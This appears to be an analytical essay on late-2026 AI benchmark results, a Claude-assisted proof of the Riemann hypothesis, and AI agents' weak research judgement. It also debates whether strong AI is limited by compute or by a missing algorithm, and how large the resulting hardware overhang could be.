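The first and last scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI found errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, and in June 2026 it published a corrected set of 43 Tier 4 problems. A model gets no credit for a correct solution if the stored answer is wrong, so some of the old scores were probably too low. But errors can't explain most of the rise from about three problems solved to nearly all of them.

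OpenAI also paid for the benchmark and has the problems and solutions for 28 of the original 48. If this access had helped its models, they should have done better on those 28 than on the 20 that Epoch AI withheld. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 per cent of the problems OpenAI had and 55 per cent of the others, though the difference could be due to chance.

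A much more famous problem was solved in November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. He developed the proof, which no human fully understands yet, with an internal version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the proof runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, and that the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, which work on Lean and its library of mathematics, certified it the next day.

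Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes how the mathematician, Alpöge, and Claude divided the work. Alpöge started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. That proof uses a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers, so he replaced it with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Near the end, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me". Alpöge therefore chose the approach, and Claude carried it through steps he had not yet mastered. The proof is strong evidence that Claude can carry out an approach better than almost anyone, but weaker evidence that it can choose one, because nobody knows whether Claude would have thought of starting from the 1969 proof.

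### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 requires no specialist knowledge. The player gets a simple turn-based game without instructions and must experiment to learn what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public, and people can solve all of them. When the test came out in March 2026, the highest-scoring AI, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, got 0.50 per cent, according to ARC Prize's paper on the test.

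Six months later Astra scored 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game and stores its memory. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model writes. The other harness uses OpenAI features that retain the model's hidden reasoning from earlier turns and compress long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results at several settings for how much the model reasons before it acts.

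| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Cost | Harness with OpenAI's features | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

With OpenAI's bookkeeping features, Astra did better on the lowest reasoning setting than the same network did on the highest setting without them. The run with the features also cost less and used less computing power.

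ARC Prize treats 62.7 per cent as the fair figure for comparing companies, because every model gets the same harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* compares it with 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and points out that many news reports, including its own, had wrongly compared Sol's 7.8 with Astra's 99.9. Astra's 99.9 per cent is still a real result, because a person playing the game remembers what she was thinking two moves ago, and a harness that discards the model's earlier thinking makes the game harder for the model than for her. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a large gain for Sol from the same kind of features.

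With OpenAI's features, Astra used fewer moves than the median successful player on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure, because it thought even an AI that solved the games might need far more moves to work them out. The result challenges the view of critics such as Sutskever that models need far more examples than people do. They can reply that the count leaves out everything Astra learned in training, though it also leaves out everything the human players had learned before the games.

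### Two research papers

The games have fixed rules and a definite way to win, and each Tier 4 problem has one right answer, but research often has neither. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested AI on two questions from papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but not yet made public, so the AI couldn't look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is given data unlike any it has been given before.

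For each question, an agent (a model that can use a computer by itself) had six days, $3,000 worth of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and separate credits for running experiments on graphics chips. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' results as they would a conference submission, on a scale from 1 to 6. They gave one result a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

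The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The original authors found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own.

The trouble began when those ideas failed. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other tried six approaches on small or artificial data, gave up on all of them within 14 hours, and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed it, called that "a huge leap". AI reviewers built into the setup repeatedly told the agents that their papers weren't good enough, often for the same reasons the human reviewers gave later, and the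 agents responded by adding caveats.

Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent, although they could check the balance at any time, so a shortage of computing power while they ran did not stop them. Kirgis and colleagues think more time would only have produced longer papers with the same faults. More reasoning did help, since trial runs without it went worse, and a larger training run might still produce a model with better judgement. When the researchers repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, it made most of the same mistakes, but it used up its budget in just over two days and had little left for writing.

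Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control, and they disclose this. The companies have also replaced the models. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and it has drawn similar complaints. The blogger Zvi writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that it solves extremely hard problems but has trouble working out what the user wanted. In a test on real spreadsheets and reports, the model got 62.5 per cent of the questions right on all five attempts, according to OpenAI's own results, reported in International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). An employer would expect an analyst to be more consistent.

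Some apparent gaps come from how people build tests. When Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its index of AI ability in October, it removed questions that models no longer got wrong and added harder ones. The best model scored 58. Even the best model will always fall short of 100 on an index that keeps getting harder, so the missing 42 points don't measure the distance to strong AI.

### Whether this is strong AI

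When Astra came out, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither gave a definition or a test. OpenAI does define AGI, in terms of outperforming people at most economically valuable work. But EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) points out that OpenAI published no score for Astra on GDPval, its own test of professional work.

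ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra met that standard in ARC-AGI-3's games, and ARC Prize counts the result as meaningful progress. But the games are small and predictable, and ARC Prize had said from the start that even a near-perfect score would not prove AGI.

The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, used a different and very demanding definition, under which an AGI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050. The experts answered in April and May, before Astra existed, but the late date is also easy to understand given a definition that no human has ever met.

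ARC Prize's definition is about how well a system learns, and the Institute's is about how well it performs once it has learned, so a system could meet either one alone. A program that learned any new job as fast as a bright school-leaver would be AGI for ARC Prize, even if most accountants would outperform it on its first day in their job. A slow learner could still meet the Institute's definition if it had absorbed centuries' worth of practice in every profession.

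Strong AI in the argument's sense only has to match people, which is less demanding than the Institute's standard. The systems of late 2026 probably still fall short on cognitive tasks such as choosing a research direction, knowing when to abandon it, and understanding what a client wants. Driving is a less clear example. When Elon Musk said after the Riemann proof that superintelligence had arrived, LeCun replied that AI still can't drive everywhere without help, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours. One reader answered that the 17-year-old had had 17 years of training (NDTV, *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'*, 2026).

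A stricter definition of strong AI makes the premise more likely to be true but weakens the conclusion. By the Institute's standard, strong AI doesn't exist if AI is merely average in even one occupation. Something is then missing, but it may be only what that occupation requires. In 1998, what was missing had to account for nearly everything a mind does. By a loose enough definition, the premise is now false, and the argument no longer supports the claim that anything is missing.

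### Where the gains came from

Until 2025, each numbered GPT model used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August, and Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably used less, though it is the better model. The compute figures are estimates because OpenAI hasn't published the actual numbers. If the old trend had continued, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?* on the AI news site Transformer.

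Training has two stages. In pre-training, a network learns to predict huge amounts of text. Post-training then shapes the result, and until 2024 it typically used about a hundredth as much compute. Around September 2024, researchers found that they could make post-training far more productive by using reinforcement learning to strengthen the chains of reasoning that led to right answers. Models trained this way also reason at greater length after training, so a larger share of compute goes to inference.

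Epoch AI estimates that the new methods gave the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. Suppose a company spends $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. With the new methods, it could get an equally good model by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training, or $22 million instead of $202 million.

OpenAI could have combined the new methods with a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, data and computing power for all the experiments this would have taken, while competitors were ahead of it in programming. The saving also couldn't last, because by one estimate developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate the $2 million would become $200 million in eight months, making post-training as expensive as the largest pre-training runs. Epoch AI therefore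 expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Whether it did is unknown, because the companies keep these totals secret and there seems to be no public estimate for any closed frontier model of 2026.

People who think computing power sets the pace can point out that Epoch AI's comparison covers only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more computing to develop once experiments are included. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow used Meta's eight Llama 3 models to work out how much a larger pre-training run usually helps, and found that GPT-4.5 did at least as well as its compute predicted. GPT-4.5 therefore didn't show that larger models had stopped improving, though it was poor value compared with the new methods. It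 was also too large for any single cluster, and *GPT 4.5*, a page of technical notes, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect as saying that the company had to train it across several.

Reinforcement learning only works on a network that already solves problems occasionally, because a network that never succeeds earns no reward to learn from. Getting a network to that level required earlier spending.

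People who think algorithms were missing can cite the same history. OpenAI had enough computing power to train GPT-5 when it was training GPT-4.5, a less capable model. Most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, and some models that used more were no better than their rivals. Running the models of 2025 more times would not have produced the scores of 2026 either. When Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on FrontierMath 32 times, the share of problems it had solved at least once was levelling off below 50 per cent. Errors in the test probably account for part of that ceiling, but not all of it.

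The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.50 to 62.7 per cent between March and September, and the speed of that rise also suggests a change of method. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, or 2.2-fold in six months. But if post-training compute was still growing tenfold every four months, it rose about thirtyfold over the same period, and growth in computing power could explain much more of the improvement.

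The argument from large clusters would have given the right answer about GPT-5. In February 2025, someone looking at GPT-4.5 could have correctly concluded that OpenAI was missing something other than computing power for its final training run. But researchers had known the basic method since autumn 2024. OpenAI still had to learn how to use it well on large models, and that took a great many experiments on its clusters.

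The gains since then are harder to attribute to compute or to better methods. If OpenAI trained Astra with about as much compute as GPT-4.5, most of the gains must have come from better methods. If it used a hundred times as much, the old trend resumed after a pause, and GPT-5 was the exception.

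## What follows if the machines are already large enough

If the argument from large clusters is right, strong AI is missing only one algorithm, and whoever finds that algorithm won't have to wait for a bigger machine. OpenAI was in the same position with GPT-5 in February 2025, when it had enough chips to train the model and lacked only the method.

AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines the term as a situation in which there is already enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems when somebody develops the software. If the software comes while hardware is still expensive, the first strong AI will be costly and stay rare. The term has other meanings too. A comment on *Taboo "compute overhang"* suggests using it for the possibility that people are one or a few easy insights away from building AGI on a much smaller budget than that of the largest training runs. This meaning concerns the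 cost of building the first AGI rather than the number of copies existing machines could run.

### Counting the copies

If one mind needs 10^15 FLOP/s, the cluster of 200,000 H100 chips is fast enough to run 200,000 copies at human speed, provided they fit in its memory. Since they wouldn't sleep, they would work as many hours as 840,000 people working 40 hours a week. The owner might instead run 2,000 copies at 100 times human speed, and each would do a year's thinking in less than four days. Salamon (2011) expected something like this if software is the bottleneck, because by the time the software is ready, the hardware may be able to run it far faster than a person thinks.

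All this assumes the first mind has finished training. Suppose training takes as much computing as one copy uses in R years of work. A cluster that completes training in one year can then run R copies. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Steven Byrnes puts R at about 20 for a person, since an engineer spends about twenty years growing up. He contrasts this with AI forecaster Holden Karnofsky's estimate of several hundred million for AI.

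The more computing power training takes, therefore, the larger the overhang. A company that can barely afford to train its first strong AI may be able to run an enormous number of copies on the same chips. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (devrandom, 2024) estimates that the hardware needed to train an AGI similar to a language model could run millions of copies at once. This kind of overhang can occur even if no algorithm is missing, so people who think computing power limits progress should expect it too.

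### Early and gradual, or late and sudden

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examines a popular argument for human-level AI before 2060. According to that argument, processors more powerful than a brain will become cheap within several decades, and somebody will write the software within two decades after that. The "singularity" in the title is the extremely rapid change that some people expect once AI can improve itself.

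Sandberg summarised their response in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). He thought the weak step was from hardware to software. Hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science had grown twentyfold, but AI's intelligence had not grown nearly as much. Shulman and Sandberg suspected that progress depended on rare insights and on experiments that researchers have to do one after another. Ten thousand people probably can't do in one year what a thousand people do in ten years.

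If hardware is the limit, somebody will build the first human-level AI when the largest affordable machine can barely run it. Little capacity will be left for copies, and further growth must wait for more chips. If software is the limit, hardware keeps improving while researchers search for the algorithm. Suppose, for illustration, that the affordable machine doubles in power every two years.

| Years between sufficient hardware and the algorithm | Copies the machine can run on the first day |
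|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 32 |
| 20 | about 1,000 |
| 30 | about 33,000 |

Sandberg concluded that human-level AI would come either early and gradually or late and suddenly, and found a late but gradual arrival hard to argue for. He considered a sudden arrival more dangerous because societies would be unprepared and the developers would be tempted to compromise on safety. He mentioned deliberately slowing Moore's law as one remedy, though he doubted that anyone would want to.

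The summary treats the first AI as a program that somebody writes and then runs, so it leaves out the spare computing capacity that training would create. Its premise that ten thousand people can't do ten years of research in one also weakens the case for a sudden change, because 200,000 copies of a mind couldn't compress research very much either. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* similarly argues that a robot factory's productivity won't double in ten minutes, however many engineers work on it. Running fewer copies at higher speed would help with thinking that has to happen in sequence, but even a very fast mind would have to wait for its experiments to finish.

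### Byrnes's gaming PC

Byrnes thinks the overhang is already enormous. In January 2023 he gave a 75 per cent chance that a PC with Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, could run an AGI as inventive as the mathematician John von Neumann at human speed. He gave an 85 per cent chance that a gaming PC of 2033 could run one at at least a fifth of human speed. In both estimates he allowed researchers about three years to make the algorithm efficient after they discover it.

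Byrnes started from Carlsmith's count of the signals that cross synapses, but considered 10^13 to 10^14 a second more realistic than 10^13 to 10^15. He also allowed one operation for each signal, the bottom of Carlsmith's range. This gives at most 10^14 FLOP/s, and the card does 8.3 × 10^13. He expected that programming the brain's method directly, instead of imitating neurons, would reduce the computation needed by perhaps another factor of 100, though he said he was not justifying this number.

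He later added an example from the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who wanted a perfect imitation struggled to run it on a 3,000-megahertz PC, while imperfect but playable imitations had run on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. Accepting imperfection therefore cut the required clock speed by a factor of about 120. But those programmers could check whether the game still played properly after each shortcut, which nobody can yet do for a model of the cortex.

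Memory is a weaker part of his case. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes, which would fit on the 24-gigabyte card. After a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who is said to have memorised at least 9,000 books, he raised the limit to about 100 gigabytes but kept his original probabilities.

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes extended the estimate to training. He guessed that one consumer graphics card could train a human-level AGI from scratch, though it might take many months, and that researchers would more likely use something like ten H100s for a couple of weeks. He expected training to take a thousandth of the compute used for language models in 2022. A thousandth of GPT-4's training compute is 2 × 10^22 FLOP, which ten H100s at full speed would complete in 23 days, roughly matching his guess of a couple of weeks.

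Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex. Eight billion people with basically the same brain design have learned to farm, run companies and build rockets without anyone redesigning their brains for each job. No one knows how the cortex learns, so at least one very powerful learning algorithm remains undiscovered. Byrnes thinks language models lack this algorithm and compensate with huge amounts of computing and engineering.

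Byrnes expects a sudden change because a brain-like algorithm would look unimpressive for most of its development. A language model gets many useful abilities early by imitating human text, but a brain-like algorithm would have to work everything out for itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned board games by playing against itself. A method that can reach human level this way can probably surpass it with more training, because it doesn't rely on people's answers. Byrnes guesses that going from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research and at most about two calendar years, and that it might all happen in one training run.

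If existing machines are already large enough, tens of thousands of groups could train a superintelligence, and governments could not control this by monitoring the largest data centres. Byrnes also rejects the policy argument that inventing AGI sooner is safer because fewer chips would be available to it, since the surplus of chips already exists if a gaming PC is enough for AGI.

One objection is that somebody would have found such a valuable algorithm by now. Byrnes admits that such late breakthroughs are rare where there is so much profit to be made. But he points out that people took a long time to put wheels on suitcases, and that researchers were confused for decades about how to infer causes from data until Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework. An idea that looks simple in hindsight can still take a long time to find. However, companies have spent far more on looking for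 better AI than anyone spent on improving suitcases, so these examples only partly answer the objection.

### Cannell's reply

Jacob Cannell, who argued against Lumifer in 2015 that hardware is important, thinks an AGI on a laptop is probably impossible even with the right software. He compared it to running all of Google's search engine on a laptop. In his view, a graphics chip does about as many operations a second as a brain but has roughly a thousandth of the memory, and it moves data about a thousand times too slowly. A network the size of a brain would therefore need about 1,000 chips.

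These chips would run about 1,000 copies, but no copy would think faster than a person. A chip from 2022 could do around 1,000 operations in the time it took to fetch one byte from memory, so to avoid sitting idle, it would have to use each number it fetched for many copies at once. The copies can think about different things, but they have to share the same learned knowledge. On Cannell's figures, 200,000 chips could run 200 different minds with 1,000 copies of each. The owner couldn't run 2,000 copies at 100 times the speed instead, which matters if research depends on steps that have to happen in order.

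Byrnes answers that a brain's 100 trillion synapses hold far less information than their number suggests, so a program could store that information compactly. Cannell objected, as Byrnes understood him, that compressing the memory would greatly increase the computing needed to use it. Byrnes doubts this because, by his rough count, GPT-3 did about ten times as much thinking per operation as the brain. That comparison is inconclusive because it equates one pass through GPT-3 with one human thought.

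In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell also argues that an AI could not go from one person's ability to a whole civilisation's in days or hours. But his estimate of a thousand chips doesn't remove the overhang. That is far more than a hobbyist could run at home, though only half a per cent of the example cluster. If he is right, the first strong AI will need an expensive machine of a kind that several companies already have.

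### If computing power stays short

The first comment on *Foom & Doom 1* argues that the change will be more gradual because researchers will have a worse version of the brain-like method before they have the complete one. This version will need perhaps 1,000 times as much computing as a brain, and they will run it on the largest clusters and combine it with language models. More than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody will use a much bigger machine to automate large parts of AI research. The comment also challenges the claim that little work separates human level from superhuman level. It uses AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing itself, to estimate that going from a skilled player to one far above the best human takes 30 to 300 times as much computing.

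Chess followed this pattern. Tests with a modern chess program suggest that a 1994 desktop computer running today's software could have beaten the world champion. Nobody had that software then, so IBM won in 1997 with simpler methods and 480 special-purpose chips. Heninger (2023), in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, looked for other technologies in which a delay had led to a sudden leap and found none, although few of the technologies examined can be copied as easily as software.

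If the first strong AI is so inefficient that one copy uses the whole cluster, the number of copies will grow slowly. Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists estimates that language model algorithms become about three or four times more efficient each year. If the computing power needed to run a strong AI fell to a third each year, the same cluster would take about eleven years to go from running one copy to running 200,000.

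Companies also need their clusters to serve customers, train the next model and run experiments, so a new method has to take capacity from those uses. Managers are likely to give it only a small share until there is evidence for it, which is a particular problem for methods that work only in large runs. Once a company had a working strong AI, however, it would have every reason to free the cluster for it. Full clusters are therefore more likely to delay the discovery of strong AI than the copying that follows.

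The copies might still run short of computing for their experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* applies the kind of production function that Hanson requested in 1998, with r = −0.2. With equal weights on researchers and computing, an unlimited number of AI researchers on a fixed supply of chips could speed up software progress by at most

(½)^(1/r) = 2^5 = 32 times,

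which Forethought rounds to 30. Even with this ceiling, ten years of progress would take four months, so a shortage of chips wouldn't necessarily make the change feel gradual.

### What would tell the two pictures apart

The clearest evidence for Byrnes would be a new method that matched the best current models using very little compute. The saving would have to exceed the ordinary rate of improvement, because matching an existing model takes less compute every year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by MIRI, predicts that the compute needed will fall about twentyfold in the next year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 200 times. A small laboratory that matched last year's best model with a twentieth of the compute would therefore be on trend. If the best model took 5 × 10^26 FLOP and a new method matched it within months using 2 × 10^22, ordinary progress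 couldn't explain the 25,000-fold saving.

It would count against Byrnes's view if a brain-like method first became useful as a compute-heavy addition to language models and then improved over several years, or if a long series of new methods worked only in the largest runs. The lack of a low-compute rival so far is weak evidence either way, because he expects the new method to look unimpressive until shortly before it overtakes everything else.

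The two views also lead to different kinds of forecast. Suppose strong AI needs a training run of 10^30 FLOP with known methods, and the largest run so far used 5 × 10^26. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year, they will reach 10^30 in a little under five years. Someone who trusts the 10^30 figure can estimate when strong AI will arrive by counting chips, and each new data centre is evidence about the date.

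If an algorithm is missing, forecasters can't work out when strong AI will arrive from the number of chips. Suppose researchers have a 5 per cent chance of finding the algorithm each year. The chance that they find it within ten years is about 40 per cent, whether the largest cluster has 200,000 chips or two million. The larger cluster would only let them run ten times as many copies of the AI after the discovery. Byrnes's forecast in 2025 was "probably 5–25 years", and he didn't derive it from the number of chips. A growing cluster could bring the discovery closer by allowing more experiments, but forecasters couldn't estimate the date from this without knowing how many experiments the discovery requires.
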